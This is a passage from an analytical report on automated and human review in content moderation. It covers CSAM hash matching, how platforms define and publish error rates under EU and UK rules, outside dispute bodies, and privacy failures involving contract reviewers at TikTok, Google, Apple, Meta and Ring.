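The software's advantage over human reviewers also depends on who those reviewers were. A contractor who sees one post for a few seconds is easier to outperform than a specialist who can read the surrounding messages. If the people who judged which answers were mistakes could see the software's answer before giving their own, automation bias would make the software look more accurate than it was.

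Even a fair test of software against people would leave out two things that matter to users. First, software can repeat one mistake for everyone who posts a similar picture, as Discord's did with grids, while people's mistakes tend to be scattered. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm in a single week. Second, having a person check the files that software flags may be more accurate than using either alone. Meta's figures compare software with the reviewers it is replacing, so they cannot show how removing that check affects accuracy.

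In the autumn, Meta's platforms restricted Lula's campaign in Brazil, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). These were prominent accounts in an election season, so a cautious company might have sent the cases to a person first, though three cases don't refute an average over millions of decisions.

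### What automation spares people

Automation has a good case even if the software is no more accurate than the staff. When software alone judges a picture, no stranger sees it. Meta's precision figures imply that it removed roughly 490 million items from Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. If a person had spent one minute on each, Meta would have needed about 18,000 full-time reviewers, and they would have looked at nearly 53 million items that broke no rule. Many of those were probably public posts, where the loss of privacy is slight, but others must have been meant for a few friends.

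Reviewers would benefit too. In its announcement, Meta describes "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better suited to technology, and there is little reason for people to do more of it than necessary.

Automation also works well with human review on appeal, which exposes far fewer innocent files to reviewers than having people check every match. Meta's March announcement describes a similar design, in which software does most of the enforcement and people are involved in appeals against account closures. This design is reasonable if the appeals work, but the experiences of Hanson, Ault and Rodney suggest that Meta has been quicker to cut reviewers than to ensure that users who need one can reach one.

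### An outside reviewer without the files

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified independent body under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not Discord. It began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The centre is free for users and charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides.

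The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether it followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. Platforms must engage in good faith but do not have to follow the centre's decisions. The table compares the results in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) and *Transparency Report* (2026), which cover periods that overlap by five months.

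| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | About 10,300 |
| Default decision for the user | 52% | 72% |
| Platform overturned after review | 25% | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| Share overturned when the centre saw the content | About 52% | 59% |

According to the first report's headline, the centre overturned 77% of the decisions it considered. Most of those were defaults, which don't show who was right. The 59% figure is more informative, but it includes complaints that a platform had left harmful posts up. The centre sided with users in 52% of nearly 600 cases where they wanted their own posts restored, and in 35% of fewer than 150 cases where they wanted a closed account back.

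These figures don't measure the platforms' overall error rates, because people bring the disputes they hope to win. At another dispute body, 84.4% of the platforms' decisions were unjustified, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. The two bodies' results probably differ in large part because they receive different cases. Still, platforms lose often enough when an outsider sees the material that outside review is useful.

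Independent reviewers seldom see the content in disputes over closed accounts. The centre had more than 4,600 eligible disputes about closed Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta sent the content in fewer than 100, or about 2%. If 35% of the remaining 4,500 closures were also wrong, about 1,600 people lost accounts by mistake without an independent review of the evidence. This estimate is rough because the few cases in which Meta sent the content may not be typical.

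Privacy is only one of the platforms' reasons, and the evidence for it comes from YouTube. The centre reports that in many of the other cases, platforms said they could not locate the content or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some also argued that the law did not cover the dispute. YouTube had sent nothing by August 2025. It told Courthouse News (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025) that the centre had not set up the necessary privacy safeguards, and it refused to hand over user data without an agreement that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

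YouTube's concern was reasonable, because a body that collects thousands of disputed posts will hold nude pictures, medical details and accusations against named people, and a leak would be serious. In one of the centre's cases, Facebook had removed a Polish user's picture of someone examining himself for testicular cancer. Someone at the centre had to look at the picture to establish that Meta's exception for medical self-examination applied.

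But the user had asked the centre to review the post, so withholding it does little to protect that user's privacy. The privacy argument is stronger when the post shows other people, who have not consented, though a contract can limit who sees such material and how long they keep it. YouTube later signed a data-sharing agreement with the centre and began sending it content, so its objection could be met without abandoning outside review.

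When a platform withholds a file from the centre, one fewer organisation sees it, but any mistake goes uncorrected. The user wins by default, but the decision contains no finding that the platform could learn from, and the platform may ignore it. By August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the centre's decisions against it that it had responded to, around 100 in all, and the centre does not get consistent data on how platforms act on its decisions. Reviewing the file at least gives the platform a reason to change its decision. TikTok restored a Romanian user's account after the centre watched the video behind the ban and found that it did not degrade a protected group.

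The centre does not accept disputes about CSAM, so someone in the two fathers' position could not use it. The rule sensibly keeps such images from another organisation, but it also excludes people whose pictures are harmless, because the platform's accusation alone makes their cases ineligible.

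## EU and UK rules on human review, and the error rates reported under them

Companies that scan private messages in the EU must have a person confirm some of the material they detect before reporting it, and must publish how often their systems are wrong. The published error rates range from zero to 20%, partly because the companies count errors in different ways. UK rules on hash matching let each provider decide how many matches people should check.

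### Permission to scan private messages

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps, so a provider that scans messages for CSAM needs an exception. Regulation 2021/1232 created an exception for providers that chose to scan. It applied only to services on which people communicate with each other, so it did not cover scans of cloud storage.

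Lawmakers meant the exception to last until they agreed on a permanent law. The Commission proposed one in 2022, and it is still under negotiation. In November 2025 the Council, which represents national governments, declined to endorse the Commission's plan for mandatory scanning, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*. The European Parliament rejected a second extension of the exception in March 2026, according to *Chat Control* by Breyer, who writes as an opponent. The exception expired in early April. Google, Meta and Microsoft kept scanning without it, heise online's *Chat control* reported. In July the EU restored the exception until 3 April 2028, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt.

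### When a person has to look

The 2021 regulation required providers to ensure "human oversight and, where necessary, human intervention", in the words of the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). The 2026 regulation repeats this requirement without specifying when intervention is necessary.

A stricter rule applies to material that nobody has judged before. The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Verordnung über eine vorübergehende Ausnahme von bestimmten Vorschriften der Richtlinie 2002/58/EG* (2026), prohibits providers from reporting such material to the police or to bodies like NCMEC "without prior confirmation by a human" (translated from the German). The 2021 regulation had the same rule.

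A provider can therefore report a match with a known image without anyone opening the user's file. If a classifier finds a new image, a person must confirm it before the provider reports it. The same applies to suspected grooming (approaching a child for sexual purposes), because every conversation is new. For grooming, the regulation also preserves a right to human review and limits the software to risk factors such as age difference and the likely involvement of a child.

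The privacy protections in the rules for scanning text leave more for the reviewer to decide. The software may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what a conversation is about. A reviewer therefore has to read the messages to establish this before the provider reports the user. If the software has wrongly flagged a conversation between two teenagers, the reviewer is the first outsider to read it.

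The lighter rule for known images makes sense if a match is a copy of a listed image. The law's preamble describes a hash as a unique signature, which is roughly true of exact hashes but wrong for perceptual hashes such as PhotoDNA. An innocent image that the system wrongly matches to a known one is a new image, so on a strict reading the provider may not report it without human confirmation. However, the provider can only discover that this rule applies by opening the file. Another clause requires providers to promptly report every "substantiated and verified" suspicion, but doesn't specify whether a hash match is enough to verify a suspicion about a known image.

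The confirmation rule also covers only reports, so it does not stop a provider from closing an account because of a classifier's finding without having a person check it first. The provider must then tell the user how to complain to the company, a data protection authority and a court. None of the companies that reported on 2023 and 2024 knew of a complaint to a court.

### Different ways to count an error

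Five companies sent the European Commission figures for those two years: Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Yubo, a livestreaming and chat app for people aged 13 and over. The Commission had drawn up a standard form, but the companies did not use it, arguing that it had arrived too late in the reporting period. Each company also gave one overall error rate instead of a rate for each technology.

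| Company | Items, 2023 and 2024 | What people reviewed | Error rate, 2023 and 2024 | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,576 and 1,834 flagged | Apparently all flagged items | 1.14% and 0.54% | A flag that a reviewer did not confirm |
| Meta | 3.6 million and 1.5 million acted on | Daily samples of undisclosed size, plus appeals | 0.32% and 0.12% | An item restored after an appeal |
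| Microsoft | Over 9,000 and over 5,800 identified in the EU | Undisclosed number | None given | No rate, because of insufficient data |
| LinkedIn | 2 and 1 identified | Undisclosed number | 0% and 0% | An account restored, as a share of appeals |
| Yubo | 7,720 and 4,484 cases identified | Flagged cases | 20% and 13% | A flag on which moderators took no action |

Google's figures are the easiest to interpret. In 2024, reviewers rejected ten of the 1,834 items that its hash matching had flagged, or about one in 180. The rate was twice as high the year before, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

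Google treats the reviewer's verdict as correct when it calculates its error rate, so reviewers who confirmed every match after a glance would produce a rate of zero. The rate also excludes material flagged by classifiers. Google has specialists confirm these flags, but it did not tell the Commission how many they reject. Classifiers flagged the two American fathers' photos, and even if the rate had covered such material, the photos would have counted as correct because reviewers confirmed them.

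Google reported 503 accounts in 2024 and restored 19 after appeals, which is nearly 4%, or seven times the error rate for files. The comparison is rough because some of the 19 users may have lost their accounts a year earlier. But a higher rate for accounts would be expected if some users had an innocent explanation or had been hacked. The error rate for files doesn't include those cases because the files were matched correctly.

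According to Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations*, moderators took no action on about 20% of the conversations that its software flagged for grooming in 2023. Some of these conversations were probably worrying but didn't break a rule, so 20% is not strictly a false positive rate. Yubo also changed its policy that year and warned that this might affect its rates until moderators had learned the new one. The fall to 13% in 2024 may therefore partly reflect better-trained moderators as well as better software.

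Yubo suspended 6,780 EU accounts for grooming or sexual exploitation in 2023. If each suspension began with one flag from the software, moderators must have read roughly 1,700 other conversations and dismissed the flags. Many of the people in those conversations were probably children, since the app is open to 13-year-olds. Yubo's separate tool for detecting nudity, which can lead moderators to new CSAM, was right about 90% of the time.

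### Errors that nobody appealed

Meta counts an error only when a user appeals and wins. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) calls this measure an "overturn rate", which is a better name than the Commission's "error ratio". Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items that Meta acted on in 2024, and Meta restored about 1,800. The 95% of items that users did not appeal count as correct. Some of their owners were guilty and had no reason to appeal, but others may have been too ashamed or frightened, or may have assumed that nobody would listen.

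Meta restored 2.3% of the items that users appealed, nearly 20 times the published rate. That isn't the true error rate either, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If Meta's matches had been wrong as often as Google's were in 2024, about 8,200 items would have been mistakes, more than four times the number Meta restored. The two companies may use different lists and settings, so Meta's actual number of mistakes could be lower or higher.

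Meta has better evidence of its error rate but does not publish it. People audit a sample of its matches every day, and if the sample is random, the results would show how many matches are wrong, whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission lists all five companies together as having people audit hash matches, so a reader could easily conclude that someone at Meta looks at every match, as someone at Google seems to. Meta also has an alert for large clusters of matches, which should help it find bad entries in the database, because a harmless picture added by mistake would produce a sudden burst of matches if many people shared it.

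Meta does publish its precision for content of all kinds. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a figure of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so around 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes. Matching copies of known images should be much more accurate than judging insults or scams. But part of the gap between 9% and 0.12% must come from the way Meta counts, and its published figures are not enough to work out how much.

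LinkedIn reported an error rate of 0% for each year, but it divided zero restored accounts by zero appeals, so the rate is undefined. However, the Commission's table of complaints lists one for LinkedIn in 2024. Only two images were confirmed in 2023 and one in 2024, out of more than 20 million scanned each year, which is too few for any method of counting to produce a useful rate.

Microsoft said more openly that it had too little data. It reversed its initial decisions on 22 items in 2024, while the Commission gives 34, possibly for both years together. Microsoft identified more than 26,000 items worldwide that year, so if the 22 reversals were also worldwide, they were less than 0.1% of the items identified. Microsoft does not explain why it reversed those decisions or how many items people checked.

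Microsoft also recorded no complaints from the EU. That figure covers contacts with its privacy team and data protection officer about this use of scanning technology, so it might not include users who asked customer support to restore an account.

Microsoft uses trained analysts to review images associated with the hashes it receives from charities and other companies. This can catch an incorrect entry before it harms anyone, but it doesn't prevent false matches with images that only resemble a listed one.

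### One system, four error rates

An invented case shows the effect of these definitions. A system flags 10,000 files, each from a different user, and 100 of the files are innocent. A reviewer who opens every file rejects the flags on 80 of the innocent ones. If the company acts without review, 10 of the 100 innocent users and 99 of the other 9,900 appeal, and five of the innocent users win.

| Method | Calculation | Error rate |
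|---|---|---|
| True share of innocent files | 100 out of 10,000 | 1% |
| Flags a reviewer rejected, as at Google | 80 out of 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Items restored out of all items acted on, as at Meta | 5 out of 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Accounts restored out of all appeals, as at LinkedIn | 5 out of 109 | 4.6% |

The rates also measure mistakes at different stages. The European Commission says its statistics cover only the technology, not human review. For Google and Yubo, this means the rate counts mistakes that a person caught, generally before they could lead to a report. These companies could have reported far fewer innocent people than the rate suggests, and those reports would come from mistakes that reviewers missed. Meta's rate counts mistakes that had already led to a user losing a file or an account.

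The Commission nevertheless concludes that flagged material is "overwhelmingly confirmed as such upon human review". For known images, the only rate in its table that directly supports this is Google's, which is based on 3,410 flags over two years. Meta acted on 5.1 million items in the same period. The Commission therefore had evidence of human confirmation for fewer than one in a thousand of these items, though its conclusion may well be right because hash matching is generally accurate.

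The report is less reliable on classifiers. It cites Thorn, a child-safety organisation, for a tool that can be set to 99% precision, and adds that this means a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But precision of 99% means that one flag in 100 is wrong, while a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that the tool flags one innocent file in 1,000. Both figures can be true only if at least about one in eleven of the files scanned is CSAM.

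CSAM is rare on real services. Microsoft identified about one item in 370,000 as CSAM in 2024. At that rate, a classifier that flagged 0.1% of innocent files would produce about 370 false flags for every true one. EU law would require a person to review each flagged file before the company could report it, so reviewers would open hundreds of private files to find one that was illegal. To avoid this, a provider would have to set a much higher threshold for flagging files, and its classifier would miss more abuse.

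The Commission had too little data to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no sign that the scanning was disproportionate. Under the 2026 regulation, it must issue a new reporting form within three months of the law taking effect. The regulation again requires companies to report the number and share of their errors but doesn't define an error, so the form will have to define one if the next figures are to be comparable.

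### Reports that the police set aside

Critics of scanning often point to Germany, where the police find that about half of the reports they receive describe no crime. The BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), an annual survey of sexual offences against children, counts 205,728 reports from NCMEC to the BKA, the federal criminal police. Of these, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law. The year before, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag (2025), 89,336 were relevant, about half of the 180,287 that Germany received.

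The other half are probably not all false positives, since that would make the companies' error rates implausibly high. A report can be irrelevant to German police even when the software worked perfectly. American companies report what appears to be illegal under American law, and the same picture may be lawful in Germany. Sweden told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law. EU law leaves countries some freedom in how they treat consensual sexual activity between young people, so a picture that two teenagers exchanged could be a crime in one country and not in another.

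Other reports describe a crime but leave the police with nothing to pursue, for example because the user's address is missing. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, Holger Münch, the head of the BKA, said that his office forwarded about 16,000 cases to the German states out of roughly 205,000 reports. He also said that police can currently identify a suspect from 75% of leads, and expected this to rise to 95% if internet companies had to keep records of users' addresses for three months.

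Sweden may also combine several reports about one person into a single police case, which would reduce the number of cases even if every report were correct. The German total covers every kind of service that reports to NCMEC and includes grooming as well as images. Google's error rate covers hash matches in private messages, so dividing one figure by the other would not give useful information about either.

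Differences in software cannot explain how much the figures from other countries vary. The table compares counts for 2024. The count of relevant German reports comes from the survey by BMI, BKA and UBSKM, and the others come from the European Commission.

| Country | Reports | Smaller number that the police counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 received | 106,353 relevant under German law | 52% |
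| Denmark | 10,918 received | 2,097 cases opened | 19% |
| Belgium | 26,752 by NCMEC's count | 4,284 that police could act on | 16% |
| Latvia | 6,618 by NCMEC's count | 30 reports counted after excluding those without proceedings | 0.5% |

The same large American companies report on users in all four countries, so their software is very unlikely to be a hundred times less accurate in Latvia than in Germany. Latvia explained that only some of the reports it receives contain signs of a link to the country. Its total also excludes reports that did not lead to criminal proceedings, whereas Germany counts reports about possible crimes whether or not anyone is charged. The Danish share has fallen from 33% in 2022, when police opened more cases from fewer reports.

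Irish figures show why case outcomes are a poor measure of false positives. Ireland received 13,334 reports in 2024 and counted 73 identified children. It gave a figure of 72 charges and summonses instead of a number of convictions. Some of these probably arose from earlier years' reports, and many of the 2024 reports may still lead to charges. The figures do not show how many reports concerned an innocent picture.

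To learn that, police would have to record why they set a report aside. A useful record would distinguish between pictures that show no abuse, pictures that are legal locally, duplicates, and reports with no identifiable suspect. Almost no country gives the Commission even part of this information. Only Finland and Denmark distinguished repeat reports from the rest, and Finland could give only an estimate for 2024.

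The irrelevant reports still intrude on privacy. BKA staff look through reports for starting points for an investigation, and in 2024 they found about 99,000 that were not relevant under German law. Even if nearly all of these contained what the companies thought they did, the people concerned had not committed a crime in Germany, yet their names or private files had reached a foreign organisation and the federal police. Even an accurate reviewer at an American company will not prevent this by checking only whether an image meets the American definition.

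### Britain's appropriate proportion

British law leaves more of the decision to the provider. Ofcom issues codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, and those on illegal content have applied since March 2025. Mondaq's *New UK CSEA reporting rule takes effect for user to user services* notes that the codes recommend tools such as perceptual hash matching for certain high-risk services that store or share files. Unlike the EU regulation, which concerns private messages, the codes concern what users share publicly.

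Ofcom asks providers that match hashes to have people review an appropriate proportion of the matches, but sets no percentage. The proportion depends on how accurate the matching is, so a provider whose system makes many mistakes should check more. Ofcom applies the same reasoning in its 2026 draft guidance on intimate images. A provider that has just started matching doesn't yet know its accuracy, so it has to review matches before it can work out how many it should review.

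The table shows the highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, when a provider checks a random sample of matches and finds no mistakes.

| Matches checked, none wrong | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits depend almost entirely on the number of matches checked, not the proportion, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. One per cent of Meta's 1.5 million matches would be 15,000, which is more than enough to measure its accuracy. One per cent of 1,000 matches is ten, and finding no errors in those ten would still be consistent with one match in four being wrong. A small service therefore has to review most of its matches to get a useful estimate, while a very large one needs to review only a tiny fraction.

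Reviewing a sample of matches does not correct errors outside it. If Google had checked a random 10% of its 1,834 matches in 2024, it would probably have found one of the ten mistakes. The other nine users could have been reported to NCMEC. But reviewers would have opened only one innocent file, instead of the ten in a full review. This privacy benefit is small for public posts, because other people could already see the file, so there is good reason to review more of them than are needed to estimate the error rate.

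A provider can catch more mistakes with the same effort by choosing which matches to review. Perceptual matches near the threshold are more likely to be lookalikes than closer matches are, and an entry that has already produced one wrong match may produce more. But a sample of doubtful cases overstates the system's error rate, so a provider that wants to report the rate accurately also needs to review a random sample.

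UK and EU data protection law allows a company to use only the personal data it needs for a given purpose, which limits what reviewers should see. What they need depends on the task. A reviewer checking whether two images match rarely needs the user's name or the surrounding messages, but one deciding whether to close an account may need both, since the image alone can mislead. The EU's 2026 regulation also requires internal procedures to prevent misuse of the data and unauthorised access to it.

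A mistake in an unreviewed match is now more serious in Britain, because providers must report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency. According to Mondaq, a provider based in Britain must report all such content that it has detected and not already reported, and a foreign provider must report content linked to the UK. Mondaq advises providers to make sure that detected content enters a process that can support a report. If a provider reviews 5% of its matches and sends the rest straight into that process, the agency's staff will be the first people to check the other 95%. The EU forbids reporting without prior human review for new images and grooming, but allows it for matches with known images.

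## Who the reviewers are, where they work and what they can see

EU and British rules call for a person to review some matches, but they largely let the provider choose the reviewer. The reviewer may be a child-safety specialist at Google or a contractor paid $10 a day. How much review intrudes on privacy depends heavily on what reviewers can open, copy and pass on.

### Specialists and contractors

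Google has its own child safety team for CSAM. According to Jasper, Google confirms matches and checks every hash it receives from outside organisations before adding it to its own list, and a member of the team reviews appeals. If the same small group does all three jobs, its members gain a lot of experience, but close colleagues of the first reviewer decide the appeals. Jasper describes the reviewers' professional backgrounds and access to counselling, but not how many there are, which countries they work in or whether all are employees.

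Outsourcing firms do much of the other review. Teleperformance, a Paris-based call-centre company, had 420,000 employees and about 1,000 clients when Forbes investigated its work for TikTok in 2022. It had opened its moderation business only three years earlier. Sama, based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023).

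Outsourced moderators, as well as in-house specialists, sometimes review CSAM. Teleperformance promised in 2022 to stop handling the most disturbing material, but The Star's *TikTok’s moderators still review child abuse despite vow to exit* (2023) found that some of its roughly 500 TikTok staff in Tunisia were still reviewing child sexual abuse in March 2023.

Pay varies enormously between countries:

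| Place and date | Employer and client | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| El Paso, Texas, about 2020 | Teleperformance, for TikTok | $18.50 an hour |
| El Paso, Texas, 2026 | Teleperformance, client not named | $16 an hour |
| Colombia, 2022 | Teleperformance, for TikTok | As little as $10 a day |
| Nairobi, 2021 | Sama, for OpenAI | About $1.32 to $2 an hour |

The older El Paso figure comes from a moderator who spoke to Forbes, and the newer one from Teleperformance's job notice *Social Media Content Moderator*. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) reported on the Colombian moderators. The Nairobi figure comes from a TIME investigation cited in The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*. Sama's staff were labelling tens of thousands of text passages about sexual abuse, violence and hatred as AI training data for OpenAI, so their work is not evidence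 of who looks at pictures that people upload to ChatGPT.

Poor training threatens accuracy more directly than low pay does. A former supervisor in El Paso told Forbes that high turnover often left young or inexperienced employees in charge of training. Another former manager said trainers were under pressure to pass people who weren't ready. When one moderator asked her bosses to tell TikTok that the staff needed more time, they answered that the contract was signed and TikTok could replace them.

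The EU's Digital Services Act should make it easier to compare platforms' moderation workforces. Large platforms published their first reports in a common format in February 2026, according to the European Commission. Maynard, who compiled the reports, notes that they separate a platform's own moderators from external ones and break both groups down by language.

These headcounts cover all kinds of moderation, and child abuse is a tiny part of that work. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which predates the common format, counts 741,820 legal notices about YouTube content in the first half of 2025. Of these, 43 concerned child sexual abuse and 422,018 concerned copyright. Software alone handled about 30% of the YouTube notices and 66% of those about Google Maps. The report covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Google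 Photos or Drive, where a reviewer is more likely to open a private family picture.

### TikTok's training file

The best-documented failures to control access to private material come from training, product improvement and customer support. None is known to have involved reviewing hash matches, so they show what people can do with that material but not how many of a machine's mistakes reviewers catch.

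According to Forbes, TikTok moderators in El Paso consulted a shared spreadsheet called the Daily Required Reading to decide how to tag new posts. It contained thousands of posts that TikTok had removed, arranged by the rule they broke, with one tab for CSAM. Whitney Turner, a former moderator, estimated that pictures, videos and descriptions of child abuse made up about a quarter of the file.

A former manager thought that hundreds of people in El Paso could open the spreadsheet, and that Teleperformance staff in other American offices and TikTok employees could too. Some could open it from home. One former moderator said that during training she saw a sexual video of a child, but that she never came across such material on the job.

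TikTok told Forbes that its training materials had strict access controls and no visual examples of CSAM, though it conceded that contractors might have their own processes. Teleperformance said it did not use explicit videos of child abuse in training, and later added that an internal audit had found no evidence of such images, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023). But several former employees, including one from the office in Boise, Idaho, gave Forbes similar descriptions of the file. Three who left in May, June and July 2022 said it was still in use when they left.

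American law lets a company keep reported CSAM for a limited time (90 days in 2022) to help the authorities. The company must "minimize the number of employees" with access and store the material securely. Yiota Souras, NCMEC's general counsel, told Forbes that whether careless handling becomes a crime depends on who can see the files and how the company protects and copies them.

Moderators need to learn which posts break the rules. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, thought a company could teach this without real posts. That is easier for obvious violations than for the borderline pictures that cause most of the trouble, but the company could limit real examples of those to a few specialists. A general moderator who only has to pass suspicious files to the specialists doesn't need to see the examples. The children in the spreadsheet also gained nothing from the extra viewings,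 because TikTok had already removed the posts.

### Recordings that began by mistake

Voice assistants are supposed to start recording when someone says a phrase such as "Hey Google", but sometimes other sounds trigger them. To find these errors, known as false accepts, somebody may have to listen to a conversation that the device should never have recorded. False positives in content matching create the same difficulty.

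In 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained leaked Google Assistant recordings that Google's contractors had been reviewing to improve speech recognition. According to Cluley's *Google contractors told to stop listening to conversations*, VRT listened to more than a thousand and found 153 that Google should not have had. That is up to 15%, though the leaked clips may not have been typical. Other press reports that year described contractors hearing intimate conversations through Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri.

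Hamburg's data protection commissioner began proceedings to stop Google's review of audio recordings for three months, the longest provisional ban the GDPR allows. Google suspended the review across the EU before he could issue an order, according to The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019). *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019) reports that Apple suspended its own programme, Amazon let users opt out, and Irish and British regulators also made inquiries.

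Apple later made human review of Siri recordings opt-in, and Google offers an opt-out for its Gemini assistant, UploadVR reports. Asking for consent works well for speech recognition because a company can improve it using recordings from volunteers. It would not work for detecting CSAM, since anyone storing illegal images would decline review. People whose files match by mistake therefore have only the limits on the reviewer to protect their privacy.

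The lawsuits took much longer. Apple agreed to a $95 million settlement in December 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). A judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026, seven years after the case began. About 1.49 million people filed claims. In *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, Rijo (2026) expects device buyers to get $18 to $56 each and people in the privacy group to get about $2 to $10.

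Those sums are a poor measure of the harm done by human listening. Users also complained that Google had used accidental recordings for advertising, and Google denied wrongdoing. The court had earlier refused to let people whose recordings went to a human reviewer sue as a class. The settlement still pays users whose recordings reached an outside review firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit* (2026).

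Apple's case continues in France, where prosecutors referred an investigation to the country's cybercrime office in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025). The investigation stems from the testimony of Thomas Le Bonniec, a former contractor who said he and others had listened to thousands of recordings. He wants to know how many Apple has made since 2014 and where it stores them. Apple has said it never used Siri data for marketing profiles, according to SC Media, but that doesn't answer either question.

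### Footage from smart glasses

Meta's smart glasses have a camera, a microphone and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers at Sama in Nairobi were watching some of the footage and labelling it to train Meta's AI. The workers described footage of people having sex, changing clothes and coming out of the bathroom naked. They also saw bank cards, and transcripts in which users talked to the assistant about crimes and protests.

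Meta told Fortune that, like many other companies, it may review data from people who use its AI so that it can improve its products, and that it filters the data to protect privacy. Hong reported the reply in *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026), an article about an American lawsuit filed in March. In August the plaintiffs extended the suit to bystanders. They argue that even someone who agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let strangers overseas watch the recording. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

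The bystander argument also applies to matched files. A user may have accepted terms that let a provider inspect photos, but the friends and children in those photos have not.

Kenya's data protection office confirmed on 31 March that it was investigating (HapaKenya, 2026). In April Meta ended its contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reported that the workers had six days' notice. It is not clear whether Meta cancelled because workers had talked to journalists, but other contractors will probably conclude that it did. Former or current workers were the source of the reports about TikTok, Siri and the glasses.

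### Looking without a reason

Ring, an Amazon company that sells home security cameras, gave its staff far more access than any match reviewer needs. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos until September 2017 and download them without restriction until July 2017.

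Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". Ring's systems did not detect him, but a colleague did. Her supervisor at first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts, and did not take the matter further until noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls".

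Ring then required customer service agents to get the customer's consent, but left hundreds of other workers with full access. The following January, an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. Ring restricted access again in February 2018, and a year later began requiring most staff to get the customer's consent. The FTC concluded that Ring does not know how many times people had spied on customers before then, because it did not monitor access properly. A proposed settlement required Amazon to pay $5.8 million and delete algorithms derived from videos that Ring had reviewed unlawfully, according to EPIC's *FTC Finds Amazon Ring Cameras Responsible for “Egregious Violations of Users’ Privacy”* (2023).

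Match reviewers can do their job without being able to search users' files. The system chooses a file and puts it in a queue, and a reviewer who can open only that file can't go looking for an ex-partner's photos. This restriction is probably the most valuable privacy protection in the review process. A provider weakens it by letting reviewers explore the rest of the account, as Google's reviewers did after they confirmed the flag on Mark's photos of his son.

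### Showing the reviewer less

Providers also have reason to limit what reviewers see to protect the reviewers themselves. Former Sama moderators who worked for Meta have been diagnosed with work-related PTSD (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025), and in November 2026 moderators in Kenya were still pressing Meta over damage to their mental health (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). Several common ways of making a picture less distressing also protect its owner's privacy, but each removes information that a reviewer may need.

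Blurring faces can hide who is in a picture. Meta automatically blurs them in the footage it sends for labelling, but a former employee told the Swedish newspapers that the software sometimes misses faces, especially in difficult light. Even when a face is blurred, a tattoo or a living room may identify the person. In a suspected abuse image, blurring the face may also hide the best evidence of whether the person is 15 or 25.

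Blurring the whole picture is more useful as a first step. Many of the mistakes that led to Discord's bans would still be obvious, since a blurred chessboard looks nothing like a child. The reviewer could clear those pictures immediately and unblur only the doubtful ones. An innocent picture that shows bare skin would still need a clear view, so blurring helps least with the most intimate false positives.

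Greyscale mainly helps the reviewer, by making blood and injuries less vivid. It does little to protect the privacy of a naked person. It can also hide a rash or redness, which Google's reviewers looked for in Mark's case as signs of a medical photo. A reviewer who works in greyscale should switch to colour before deciding that a picture has no medical explanation.

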